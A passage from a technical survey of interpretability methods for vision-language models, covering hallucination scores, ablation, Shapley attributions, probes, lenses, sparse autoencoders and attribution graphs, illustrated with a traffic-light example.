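PAS(k) = (1/H) Σ_h Σ_j A_kj^(h), for j from m + 1 to k − 1

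Here k is the position of the object word and m is the number of input tokens. A higher score means the object is more likely to be a hallucination. Computing the score requires no extra runs of the model.

Hoang-Xuan and colleagues tested PAS on image descriptions from three models with 7 billion parameters. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated object scores higher than a randomly chosen real one. PAS averaged 85.0%, compared with 80.3% for the best earlier method, which uses attention to the image. The earlier method did better for MiniGPT-4 on one of the two datasets (88.0% against 85.6%).

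They interpret a high score as a sign that the model relies on its own earlier words instead of the image. In a separate test that supports this, they compared the model's prediction for the real image with its average prediction for other images. A small difference also indicated hallucination, with an average AUROC of 74.5% to 82.2% depending on the measure. But the attention results are less specific, because in the first layer, attention to the instruction worked almost as well as PAS (84.7% against 84.8% on one dataset), and attention to the start marker reached 83.5%. PAS may also increase with the number of words already generated, in which case it would partly measure how late in the description an object appears.

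PAS cannot check the answer to the traffic-light question. If the model answers with the single word "red", it has no earlier generated words to attend to, so the score is zero whether or not the light is red. Hoang-Xuan and colleagues leave question answering and errors about attributes such as colour to future work.

A more recent detector combines attention with input masking. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) measures how attention changes from each layer to the next, which gives 31 values for the 32 layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B. A small network takes these values, along with the answer's probability before and after masking. The tests include captions and questions about whether an object is present.

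### Removing the image or the text

Removing an entire input shows whether the model's predictions depend on it. Frank, Bugliarello and Elliott (2021) call this method cross-modal input ablation. In *Vision-and-Language or Vision-for-Language?*, they used it to compare the influence of images on text with the influence of text on images. They studied five models trained to fill in missing words and identify missing image regions. For data, they used 1,000 photographs with five captions each, in which human annotators had linked phrases to objects.

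In one test by Frank and colleagues, the model predicted a missing word such as "girl" with the full image, without the region showing the girl, or without any image information. They replaced the features of removed regions with an average feature vector. In the other test, the model predicted the category of a missing object with the full caption, without the phrase for that object, or without any text.

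- Removing the whole image made word prediction up to 25% worse.
- Removing the whole caption made object prediction 1% to 10% worse.
- Removing only the matching phrase made object prediction 0.5% to 3% worse.

The models thus used images to predict text much more than they used text to predict image content. Changing the training objective, the initial weights, the order of training or the masking of overlapping regions did not remove this asymmetry. Frank and colleagues suspect that it came from the training labels, which an automatic object detector produced. The detector's top prediction matched the human label in only 38% of the cases they could compare, so captions may not have helped the models predict the detector's labels.

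The 25% figure may overstate how much information the image supplied. Without the image, the models predicted words less accurately than a text-only model trained on the same kind of captions. Part of the loss may therefore have come from giving the models an unfamiliar input.

The 2021 result is about older models, in which text can influence the image representations even when it follows the image, unlike in Gemma 3. More recent experiments often keep both inputs and block attention between them, a technique called attention knockout.

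### Dividing the credit with Shapley values

A drop in accuracy does not always show how much a model relies on an input. On a benchmark of questions about photographs, LXMERT answered 72.5% correctly, but 31% without the image and 8% without the question. Parcalabescu and Frank (2022) point out in *MM-SHAP* that this comparison mainly reflects the task. A model can tell from the words "How many" that the answer is a number, but it cannot tell from a photograph alone what the question is. Accuracy also misses cases where the model used the image but misinterpreted it.

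Shapley values, a method from game theory, offer another way to divide the credit. They add the inputs one at a time in every possible order and average the improvement that each input brings. With the traffic-light rule, accuracy is 0.5 with neither input, 0.5 with only the image, 0.5 with only the question and 1.0 with both. If the image comes first, it adds nothing. If it comes second, it adds 0.5. Its Shapley value is therefore

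φ_image = ½ (0.5 − 0.5) + ½ (1.0 − 0.5) = 0.25

The question also receives 0.25, and the two values add up to the improvement of 0.5 over guessing. The interaction between the inputs is

1.0 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.5

The entire improvement comes from having both inputs together, but the equal split does not reveal this. Two very different situations would produce the same Shapley values:

| Situation | Neither | Image only | Text only | Both | Shapley value of each | Interaction |
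|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both inputs are necessary (traffic light) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Each input helps separately | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Either input is enough | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.25 | −0.5 |

Parcalabescu and Frank apply Shapley values to individual tokens and use the model's output score instead of its accuracy. Their measure, MM-SHAP, adds up the absolute values for the text tokens (Φ_T) and the image tokens (Φ_I), so that positive and negative contributions do not cancel:

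text share = Φ_T / (Φ_T + Φ_I)

They sample combinations of tokens at random and divide most images into only 16 patches, so a traffic light might share a patch with a large part of the street.

When the models judged whether a caption matched an image, the text share for matching pairs was 35.5% for LXMERT, 50.3% for CLIP and 56.6% to 64.1% for four versions of ALBEF. Parcalabescu and Frank conclude that LXMERT relies more on images than on text, which agrees with the 2021 ablation study, although an earlier measure based on accuracy had indicated the opposite. The share also depends on the input. With mismatched captions, LXMERT's text share rose to 62.8%.

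A model can have a balanced share without combining its inputs in a fusion layer. CLIP, which has no fusion layers, had the most balanced share. The share also does not measure how well a model performs the task. One version of ALBEF accepted nearly every caption, including mismatched ones, but its text share of 64.1% was close to that of a version that could distinguish matched from mismatched captions.

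Later work also divides the hidden states between the inputs. *Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Sensor Fusion* (Park, Park et al., 2025) presents such a method for driving systems that combine cameras with radar or lidar. The method runs the network on all inputs, records the ratio of output to input at each activation function, and then replaces each function with multiplication by its recorded ratio. This makes the network linear for that input, so every hidden state splits exactly into a camera part, a radar part and a constant.

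The parts sum to the output, but they can still hide an interaction. Consider a neuron that computes ReLU(r + s − 1), where r is 1 if the light is red and s is 1 if the question is about stopping. When both are 1, the output and the recorded ratio are both 1, so the method assigns 1 to the light, 1 to the question and −1 to the constant. If the question changes to "May I go?", the output and the ratio are both 0. The light's part also falls to 0, although the light is still red, so it depends on the question. Park and colleagues did not study VLMs, but the same problem would arise in any network with such a neuron.

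### Scores for pairs of image regions and words

Interactions become visible if a method scores pairs of inputs. Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions*, developed such a method for models with two separate encoders. If g(a) is the vector for image a and h(b) the vector for caption b, the model's score is f(a, b) = g(a) · h(b). They compare the inputs with a black image r_a and a meaningless text r_b, using the same four-part difference as in the traffic-light example:

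f(a, b) − f(r_a, b) − f(a, r_b) + f(r_a, r_b) = [g(a) − g(r_a)] · [h(b) − h(r_b)]

The right-hand side is a product because neither encoder depends on the other's input. The method then divides each bracket among the features of its own input. To do so, it changes the black image into the real one in 50 small steps and averages the gradients along the way. It does the same for the text. Multiplying the two sets of contributions gives a score for every pair of features, and adding up these scores gives one for each patch-word pair.

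Moeller and colleagues checked whether the patch with the highest score for an object's name lay inside that object's bounding box. In OpenAI's CLIP, it did in 79.0% of cases on one dataset, compared with 54.6% for the best alternative method. The scores can also be negative, so the same patch can support one word and count against another, which a map with a single score per patch could not show. In images with two different objects, the score between an object and its own name was positive 97.1% of the time, and the score between an object and the other object's name was negative 65.6% of the time.

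About half of the clear failures involved objects that often appear together, such as those in a bathroom or on a baseball field. The method is also limited because, for efficiency, Moeller and colleagues usually assign scores to hidden states near the end of each encoder, where each position already contains information from other patches or words.

The formula does not apply directly to a fusion layer, which processes the image and text together and where the difference does not reduce to a product. Hiding tokens and observing the output avoids this problem, and Kim and colleagues used this approach to measure interactions in models with fusion layers.

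Baniecki and colleagues, who also hide tokens, fit a simple formula to CLIP's scores for many partly hidden inputs:

predicted score = e_0 + Σ e_i + Σ e_ij

The first sum covers the visible tokens and the second covers all pairs of visible tokens. Because CLIP encodes images and texts separately, m partly hidden images and m partly hidden texts can be paired to give m² scores to fit. On two image benchmarks, this method outperformed methods that score only individual tokens. *Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing* (2026) has since applied the method to a biomedical version of CLIP.

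The fitted formula also shows what happens to an interaction in an ordinary attribution map. If each token remains visible with probability p, the single score for token i is

e_i + p Σ_j e_ij

When the image and the question are treated as one token each, the fit to the traffic-light accuracies gives e_image = 0, e_question = 0 and e_pair = 0.5. With p = 0.5, the single score for each input is 0 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, the same as its Shapley value. A map of single scores therefore divides the interaction between the inputs, so a reader cannot tell the interaction apart from two separate effects. Baniecki and colleagues cite user studies done for the visualisation tool MultiViz as evidence that people need to see pairwise interactions to understand complex multimodal models.

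Even a correct pair score does not show how the model computed its answer. If two models apply the traffic-light rule through different algorithms but give the same output for every complete and partly hidden input, any method based on hiding tokens must give them the same scores. Such a method can establish that the lamp and the word "stop" mattered together, but finding out how the model combined them requires evidence from its hidden states.

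## Reading hidden states with probes and lenses

Researchers can't read a hidden state directly, so they use probes and lenses. A probe is a small classifier that they train to predict one property from the hidden state, such as the colour of a lamp in the image. A lens usually needs no training and describes the hidden state with the words or phrases whose vectors are nearest to it.

### Training a linear probe

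To probe for the lamp's colour, a researcher collects photographs of red and green lights, runs the model on each, and records the hidden state h at a chosen position and layer. A linear probe turns h into a probability for each label:

p = softmax(Ah + b)

Training adjusts only the matrix A and the vector b, while the VLM stays fixed. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on new photographs. Repeating this for every layer shows where the colour becomes readable.

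A colour probe is a weak test of fusion because it can succeed on a visual token that depends on the image alone. A probe at a text position for the answer to "Must I stop?" or "May I go?" is a better test, because the answer depends on both the image and the question. Suppose the hidden state h at that position held the colour and the question separately, as h = r·u + q·w, where r and q are each +1 or −1 and u and w are two directions. A linear probe for a yes-or-no answer computes a single score, a·h + b, which here equals r(a·u) + q(a·w) + b. This score is additive in r and q, and no additive function reproduces the traffic-light table. If a linear probe predicts the answer in all four cases, then some earlier step has combined the inputs. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network with a nonlinear step, could combine them itself, so its success would not show that an earlier step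 had done so.

### Control tasks

Whatever the property, a powerful probe may learn the task instead of reading the answer from the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with text models and a probe for parts of speech. Their control task gives every word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag, so "stop" might always be tag 17. Because the tags have no linguistic meaning, the probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

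| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large MLP gained 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 on the control task, so its high accuracy is much weaker evidence about the model. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. In the text model ELMo, linear probes were slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The probes may have been more accurate on the first layer simply because words are easier to identify there.

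*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same tag, so the best possible probe for that task simply memorises each word's tag. Selectivity thus measures how well a probe resists memorising, and memorising is only one of the ways a probe can mislead. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, still uses selectivity to interpret probe accuracy.

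Sheta, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Behavioral Performance to Internal Competence*, applied a similar control to eight VLMs. They gave each model computer-generated pictures of simple objects with questions such as "The big brown shiny thing is in what shape?", trained a probe to predict the answer, and trained a control probe on shuffled answers. On many question types, probes on Qwen2-VL-7B and MiniCPM-o were almost perfect and far more accurate than the control. On LLaVA-1.5-7B the advantage was small, though mostly statistically significant. The probes were MLPs with 512 hidden units that took as input the average of the hidden states at all positions, visual and textual. They could therefore have done some of the combining of visual and textual information themselves, and the control with shuffled answers would not reveal this.

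### Shortcuts and held-out groups

A probe can also rely on a feature that merely correlates with the property. The red lamp is usually at the top of a traffic light, so a probe trained to detect "red" may instead detect that the top lamp is lit. Random labels don't expose this, because they are unrelated to both the lamp's position and its color.

A better guard is to keep related examples together when splitting the data. If photographs of one junction appear in both the training and test sets, the probe can recognise the junction. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026), which probes vision encoders for whether an image has been altered, keeps the original and altered versions in the same fold, so no image appears in both sets. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025), whose probes predict the coordinates of points in a chart, instead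 holds out combinations of values. The training set includes every x value and every y value, but 16 of the pairs appear only in the test set. An equivalent test for the traffic light would hold out red lights at the bottom.

Comparing dozens of layers on the test data will turn up one that does well by luck. Dai, Wang and Xie (2026), in *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer*, therefore choose the layer by cross-validation within the training data and use the test data only to measure the result.

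### Readable information that the model does not use well

Even a well-controlled probe shows only that information is available, not that the model uses it. *What do your logits know?* (2026) calls this distinction well established, and several recent VLM studies show how much availability and causal use can differ.

Zhou (2026), in *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, made 355 pairs of construction scenes that differ only in whether a worker stands near an excavator or far from it. Probes distinguished near from far scenes with an AUROC of 0.82 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 0.91 for InternVL3.5-8B, in cross-validation that kept each pair within one fold. Yet Qwen classified 74% of the far scenes as hazardous, and InternVL 100%. Both models usually gave the near scene in a pair a higher hazard score (79% of pairs for Qwen and 73% for InternVL), but the presence of a worker affected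 the score 2.4 and 3.2 times as much as distance did. When Zhou made Qwen's decision depend on the distance information in its hidden states, the share of safe scenes it classified correctly rose from 36% to 58%, while the share of hazards it detected stayed the same.

Dai and colleagues showed four models eight cards and asked them to choose three that met limits on cost, weight and other properties. They trained linear probes on the last position of the prompt, where a model can draw on both image and question. The probes predicted which cards belonged to the solution with an AUC of 0.69 to 0.73 (0.5 is guessing), but the models chose a valid set in only 6% to 13% of cases. Dai and colleagues do not conclude that the models had solved the task internally, because an AUC of about 0.7 is modest and predictions for individual cards may not combine into a valid set.

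*Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found stronger traces of a correct answer at the same position. Its images show an unusual number of something familiar, and the models often answer with the usual number. When two Qwen models made this mistake, a probe on at least one intermediate layer gave the true count a probability above 50% in 49.8% of cases for the 3B model and 62.5% for the 7B. The probes were MLPs, so they may have done some of the counting themselves, although the analysis used only layers where the probe was over 90% accurate on held-out data.

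A probe's failure is also ambiguous, because the information may still be present. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability* (2026) found that after multimodal training, linear probes recognised objects less well in the vision encoders of Molmo and mPLUG-Owl, but did better again on the output of the projector or similar module. The encoder's output must therefore have contained the information in a form that a linear probe could not easily read.

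### Three lenses, one procedure

A probe answers only the question that its labels pose. Lenses allow a more open search, because they compare a hidden state with vectors that the language model already has. Krojer and colleagues, who developed LatentLens, describe it and two older lenses as one procedure:

1. Compute a score s_j = f(h, r_j) between the hidden state h and each reference vector r_j.
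2. Select the k reference vectors with the highest scores.
3. Return the labels of those vectors.

| Lens | Reference vectors | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| EmbeddingLens | The vocabulary's input embeddings | Cosine similarity | A token |
| LogitLens | The output vectors that the model uses to predict the next token | Inner product | A token |
| LatentLens | Hidden states of words in real sentences, from several layers | Cosine similarity | A word in its sentence |

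The reference vectors determine what a lens can find. EmbeddingLens compares a hidden state with vectors for words that have no context yet. LogitLens finds the words the state would make likely as the next output, which may differ from what the state represents. For a picture of the printed word "couch", LatentLens returned "couch", while LogitLens returned "es" and "potato", which could follow it. LatentLens can also return a phrase. For a patch that showed a building, it matched "stories" in "building with many stories", where the context shows that the word means floors.

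*Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) describes a newer method that falls between lenses and probes. It treats the language model as a classifier of visual tokens and approximates that classifier with a linear function. The result is a linear probe that a researcher can define by writing a prompt.

### What LatentLens found

To build their reference set, Krojer and colleagues ran 2.99 million short image descriptions through each language model as text and stored the hidden states of the words at eight layers. They kept at most 20 contexts for each token in the vocabulary. The set could be much smaller. In a test on three models, 67% of visual tokens were interpretable with 1% of the set, compared with 72% with the full set.

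They tested 15 VLMs, made up of nine of their own projector-only combinations of a language model and a vision encoder, and six existing models. For each model and layer, they took 100 image patches. For each patch, they gave GPT-5 the picture, with the patch and its immediate neighbours outlined in red, and the top five words from a lens. GPT-5 marked words as concrete (visible in the region), abstract (related to it) or global (present elsewhere in the picture). They counted a visual token as interpretable if at least one of the five words fell into any of these groups.

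To check GPT-5, the researchers themselves labelled 1,020 instances across all three lenses, with fewer than two annotators per instance on average. GPT-5 agreed with the human majority in 84.4% of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.68.

Averaged over models and layers, LatentLens made 68% of visual tokens interpretable, EmbeddingLens 32% and LogitLens 24%. LogitLens did poorly in early layers and much better in late ones for most models, as expected from its reference vectors. LatentLens results varied less with depth in the nine purpose-built models, mostly staying between 60% and 85%. Among the existing models, Molmo-7B-D averaged 86%, but Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B averaged only 33% to 35%.

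In November 2026 Krojer and colleagues added an explanation for the low scores. A few stored word states, which they call hub neighbours, were the nearest match for most visual tokens whatever the picture showed. After the researchers rescaled each dimension of the vectors, interpretability in the three most affected models stayed at roughly 50% to 80% in all layers. So part of the difference between models came from how the lens measured similarity.

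### Early visual tokens resemble middle-layer text

LatentLens can match a visual token with text from any stored layer. Visual tokens at the input mostly resembled words that the model had already processed for several layers, rather than words at the input. With the language model OLMo-7B and a SigLIP encoder, most of the nearest matches for visual tokens at the input came from layer 8. With Qwen2-7B and SigLIP, the closest matches came from layer 16, whichever layer the visual token came from. Krojer and colleagues call this the Mid-Layer Leap, and all six existing models showed it too.

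Their explanation, like the one Shanbhag and colleagues gave for the modality gap, is that the encoder has already put each patch in context, while a word enters without any. In the nine purpose-built models, a word's hidden state often had a cosine similarity below 0.4 to its starting vector by layer 4, while visual tokens often stayed above 0.8 up to the middle layers.

In *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion by training versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B in which the visual tokens skip the early layers. When the tokens entered at layer 5, the average benchmark score was 53.3, slightly above the original model's 52.7. When they entered at layer 10, it fell to 51.3. The early layers of this model thus seem to add little to the visual tokens, which fits the idea that the tokens arrive in a form the middle layers can use.

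### What the 68% figure measures

Some tokens will pass the test by luck, since one loosely related word out of five is enough. In Krojer and colleagues' training records, GPT-5 judged about 12% of visual tokens interpretable after only 100 training steps, when the projector had learned very little, compared with 71% at the end of training. The 12% is a rough estimate of how many tokens pass by luck, so luck explains only a small part of the result.

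The standard is also lenient because it counts abstract and global matches, although 65% to 75% of the interpretations were concrete. Fan and colleagues applied a stricter standard, using the same method as EmbeddingLens to test whether a visual token inside a labelled object returned the name of that object. About 2% of these tokens did at the input and about 10% after the seventh layer. A patch of a traffic light whose nearest words were "red", "pole" and "street" would pass the lenient test but fail the stricter one. The 68% figure is therefore not the share of tokens that a lens identifies correctly.

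The figure also depends on the training task. Krojer and colleagues trained one version only to identify whether an object was in the top or bottom half of the picture. Interpretability fell by 34 percentage points, or by 30 when the language model was also trained, and none of the nearest words matched those of the captioning version. Learning to write captions apparently brings visual tokens closer to words.

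However, more interpretable tokens did not always lead to better captions. With LLaMA3-8B as the language model, the DINOv2 encoder gave 77% interpretable tokens and a caption score of 4.5 out of 10, while SigLIP gave 62% and 7.0. A token can be close to a suitable word while the details a good caption needs are missing or unused.

The phrase nearest to a token gives only correlational evidence about what the model uses. If the lamp's token lies near "red light", the model may rely on that similarity, on another part of the vector, or on a different token. Krojer and colleagues state that they did not study whether the interpretations affect what the model does. Fan and colleagues offer some evidence for whole groups of tokens. They found that about 30% of the visual tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B were nearly the same in every image and usually lay nearest to punctuation or fragments of words. Removing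 them raised the average benchmark score from 52.7 to 53.7, while removing the same number of other tokens lowered it to 50.1. This suggests that the model can do without these unreadable tokens, but it does not show that the words nearest to the remaining tokens describe the information the model uses from them.

The main limitation for studying fusion layers is that Krojer and colleagues looked only at visual tokens, which don't depend on a question that follows the image. The 68% measures how well a model's image vectors translate into language, not how the model combines them with a question. Testing how it combines them would require applying a lens at text positions, such as the last prompt position, which Dai and colleagues probed.

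### Visual properties without words

Lenses that return words can miss properties that people rarely describe. Nouns made up 45% to 50% of the nearest words that LatentLens found. Colour words made up 5% to 6% in early layers and about 3% in late ones. Words for shape or texture made up less than 1%. This may be partly because the descriptions in the reference set mostly name objects.

Kitano, Nishida and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Vocabulary*, analyzed hidden states without words, using independent component analysis (ICA). ICA searches a large collection of hidden states for axes along which the scores are as statistically independent as possible. The researchers interpreted each axis by looking at the image regions of the 100 visual tokens that scored highest on it. They applied the method to every layer of Qwen3-VL-8B, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B, using 740 photographs and no text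 prompt.

In Qwen3-VL, some axes responded to a kind of object, such as zebras or broccoli. Others responded to a place in the picture, such as the upper left, or to black regions regardless of the object. The researchers counted an axis as object-selective if most of its top 100 tokens showed the same category, and as position-selective if those tokens lay within about one token's width of each other. Object-selective axes became rarer from the early to the middle layers of all three models. In the deeper layers, they became more common again in Gemma and LLaVA, while in Qwen position-selective axes increased instead.

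Position matters for a traffic light because it distinguishes the top lamp from the bottom one, and a word lens could easily miss it. But the only evidence for colour is a set of selected examples. A small test by Fan and colleagues suggests that colour may be unreliable when an object fits within one patch, because the model's answers tended to follow the background when its colour differed from the object's. ICA also has limits. Its axes are not unique, a drop in selective axes may mean that the information has spread over several directions, and Kitano and colleagues did not test whether the models use any of the axes.

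### The image as stored for the text to read

Text positions get information from a visual token through the key and value that each attention layer computes from the token's hidden state. The model stores both in the key-value cache to avoid recomputing them for each new word. Liu, Kamath and colleagues (2025) studied these cached keys and values in *Visual Representations inside the Language Model*. The cached vectors are closer to the point of fusion than the hidden states that lenses usually examine.

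One study tested the image values of LLaVA-OneVision-7B on six visual tasks, such as outlining an object or finding the same point in two pictures. For some tasks it used a procedure much like a lens, turning the name of an object into a vector and selecting the image values with the highest inner product. The best values outperformed the projector's output on all six tasks, so the language model refines the image. In the outlining tasks, performance rose until layers 14 and 15 and then dropped steeply. These comparisons use the best result from all layers and attention heads, which favours the values somewhat.

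The model often failed to use information contained in its values. In 234 questions about which of two pictures shared the style of a third, it answered 53.8% correctly, hardly better than guessing. Averaging each picture's values and choosing the one whose average was more similar to the third's gave the right answer for about 81%. In a third of all questions, this method was right and the model was wrong. Random guesses would also be right on half of the model's errors, or about 23% of all questions, but the remaining difference is large.

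Some of the stored image keys were nearly constant from one picture to the next, and these harmed performance. When Liu and colleagues blocked text tokens from attending to them in the last ten layers, the score on a test for hallucinated objects rose from 78.1 to 81.2.

Text placed before the image can change the image values. Liu and colleagues put different sentences before photographs of motorways at night and measured how well the values labelled image regions. A sentence that correctly stated the time and place raised the score from 63.4 to 68.2. An unrelated sentence left it almost unchanged at 63.2, and one describing a city street by day lowered it to 62.1. On tasks with ordinary photographs, relevant text improved the score by only about half a point. Asking "Must I stop?" before showing the photograph could therefore change the lamp's vectors, and the results of a probe or lens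 applied to them would then reflect both image and text.

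## Sparse features and circuits

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a list of directions, called features, from a large collection of hidden states. It doesn't need the labels that a probe requires or the vocabulary that a word lens requires. Researchers work out afterwards what each feature responds to, so they may find properties that nobody thought to look for. Transcoders, a related kind of network, let researchers link features from different layers into a circuit.

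### Rewriting a hidden state as a few features

An SAE has an encoder, which gives a hidden state h a score for every feature, and a decoder, which rebuilds h from the features with the highest scores:

z = TopK(ReLU(W_enc (h − b)))

ĥ = W_dec z + b

TopK keeps the K largest scores and sets the rest to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts the two matrices and the vector b to minimize the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖². The SAE usually has many more features than h has dimensions, so concepts that overlap because of superposition can each get their own feature. For example, the SAE might rewrite the hidden state of the patch with the lit lamp as 3 times feature A, plus feature B, plus b.

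Researchers have to name feature A themselves, by collecting the image patches and words that activate it most and looking for a common theme. If the top patches all show lit red lamps, "red light" is a reasonable label, though it may not fit the weaker activations. The part of h that the SAE fails to rebuild remains unexplained.

An SAE made for text can have large reconstruction errors on images. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies SAEs for language models to visual tokens. With Gemma-2-2B as the language model, visual tokens in the early layers had high reconstruction errors and activated many features at once, and they became similar to text tokens only in the final layers. With a LLaMA model, they remained different from text tokens in every layer.

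### Features shared by images and text

Training an SAE on both images and text does not ensure that the two share features. Lee and colleagues found that the same concept often has different directions for images and text. Under idealised assumptions, they proved that an SAE with at least two features available per concept minimises its error by giving each direction its own feature. For example, one feature would respond to pictures of red lights and another to the words "red light". Counting only the features that respond to both images and text would therefore underestimate how many concepts the model represents in both forms.

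Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*, build the division into the SAE. Their version has three groups of features: one only for visual tokens, one only for text tokens, and one for both. An extra training term encourages each shared feature to be active for an image and its accompanying text together. They trained it on the middle layer of two LLaVA-1.5 models and InternVL3-8B, and used the shared group to measure how well an image supports a response:

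grounding score = |S_V ∩ S_T| / |S_T|

S_V is the set of shared features that the image activates, and S_T is the set that the response activates. If a response activates 50 shared features and the image activates 40 of those, the score is 0.8. In a test on 500 photographs, a similar score for single objects was significantly higher for real objects than for hallucinated ones in all three models.

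The researchers then used the grounding score to choose which of two responses to train a model to prefer. This lowered the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's image descriptions that contained a hallucinated object from 60.8% to 29.0%, while using a judge model's ratings lowered it only to 52.0%. The model may have made fewer errors partly by mentioning fewer objects, since the share of real objects it mentioned on another benchmark fell from 51.8% to 48.0%. But when the candidate responses came from the model itself, the score still did better than the judge (33.4% against 49.8%) with almost the same coverage. The tests only covered objects, so they do not show whether the score could detect an error such as the wrong colour for a traffic light.

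A simpler approach sorts the features a model already has. Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Cross-Modal Alignment*, treat each dimension of CLIP's shared space as a feature. Their Modality Dominance Score measures how much of a dimension's activity comes from images, averaged over M matching pairs of images and texts:

R(d) = (1/M) Σ_i |image_i(d)| / (|image_i(d)| + |text_i(d)|)

A score of 0.5 means that images and texts activate the dimension about equally. Dimensions more than one standard deviation above the average score count as visual, those more than one below as textual, and the rest as shared. One visual dimension responded to repeated patterns. One textual dimension responded to sentences about happy couples, while most of the images that activated it contained red.

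To check the groups, Yan and colleagues deleted dimensions from a CLIP model and trained a simple classifier on what remained:

| Deleted dimensions | Accuracy on images | Accuracy on texts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6% | 71.3% |
| 426 visual | 75.0% | 70.2% |
| 426 random | 75.7% | 69.4% |
| 554 textual | 76.0% | 68.3% |
| 554 random | 75.6% | 69.3% |

Deleting visual dimensions hurt image classification more than deleting random ones, and deleting textual dimensions likewise hurt text classification more. The differences are only 0.7 and 1.0 percentage points, so the score weakly separates visual from textual information.

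The cut-offs for calling a dimension "shared" depend on each model's own average score. If the average were 0.7, a dimension that images activate more than twice as strongly as texts would still count as shared. Shared features made up 34% to 82% of all features in CLIP and three variants, one of which adds an SAE, but the model in the deletion test had only 44 shared dimensions out of 1,024. Yan and colleagues tested only models of the CLIP family and did no study with human judges. Since CLIP has no fusion layers, a shared dimension in it can show that images and texts use a common code, but not that the model has combined an image with a question.

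### Grouping hidden states by neighbourhood

An SAE feature has the same direction everywhere in the space of hidden states. LENS, the method that Kachko and colleagues used to measure the separation of image and text vectors, instead fits a separate description to each region. It models a hidden state in neighbourhood k as

h = μ_k + W_k z + noise

where μ_k is the centre of the neighbourhood and the columns of W_k are ten directions along which its members vary. The researchers fitted the neighbourhoods to image–caption pairs, taking equal numbers of visual and text tokens from each pair. A judge model then named a sample of the neighbourhoods from their most typical image patches and words.

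The share of mixed neighbourhoods rises with depth in LLaVA-1.5-7B, a pattern that Kachko and colleagues call progressive late fusion. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the share peaks early, drops and then recovers slightly. Both patterns held when Kachko and colleagues changed the cut-off for "mixed" from 80% to values between 70% and 90%. The LLaVA pattern also held when they changed the number of neighbourhoods and the number of directions in each.

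Kachko and colleagues connect the early peak in Qwen3-VL with DeepStack, which adds image features again in the first three layers. This is plausible, but the two models differ in many other ways, and the study did not test Qwen3-VL without DeepStack. Even if DeepStack causes the peak, it may have little effect on the model's answers. When Du and colleagues gave the same 8B model conflicting images, changing only the later entry points did not change any answers.

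This study also uses "fusion" in a narrower sense than the definition of a fusion layer does. A mixed neighbourhood contains similar vectors from images and text, but none of those vectors has to combine an image with a question. One mixed neighbourhood in Qwen3-VL held pictures of polar bears and the words "polar bear". The judge model described another as the word "so" in various contexts, which is not really a concept that a picture and a sentence share.

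The neighbourhoods do affect what the models generate. Kachko and colleagues moved hidden states part of the way towards a chosen centre:

h′ = (1 − α) h + α μ_k

A judge model rated the text from 0 to 2 for how well it expressed the neighbourhood's concept and for fluency, and the researchers combined the two ratings. At layer 8 of LLaVA, moving visual tokens towards centres made up mostly of visual tokens gave a median of 1.31, compared with 0.23 for steering with an SAE. Moving visual tokens towards mostly textual centres gave 1.24. These figures use the best of 15 values of α for each neighbourhood, so they show the best steering can achieve, and the SAE had the same advantage. When people rated 80 outputs, LENS scored 1.64, compared with 1.43 for naming the concept in the prompt.

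Steering the visual tokens mostly failed in late layers. Kachko and colleagues suspect that the model has absorbed the visual information elsewhere by then. LENS cannot test this, because it does not identify the components that create the neighbourhoods or move information between them.

### From features to an attribution graph

SAEs have a similar limit. They describe the hidden states at one layer, but not how features there produce features in later layers. A transcoder comes closer to the computation, because it learns to imitate a layer's feed-forward network (its MLP). It takes the network's input x and tries to produce the same output:

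z = TopK(ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc))

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec ≈ MLP(x)

Each transcoder feature reads from the input along one direction and writes to the output along another. Researchers can therefore measure how strongly a later feature reads what an earlier one writes.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, introduced attribution graphs for text models at the AI company Anthropic. The nodes of a graph are the input tokens, the active features, the possible output tokens, and error nodes for whatever the transcoder failed to imitate. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t has the strength

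A_{s→t} = a_s × w_{s→t}

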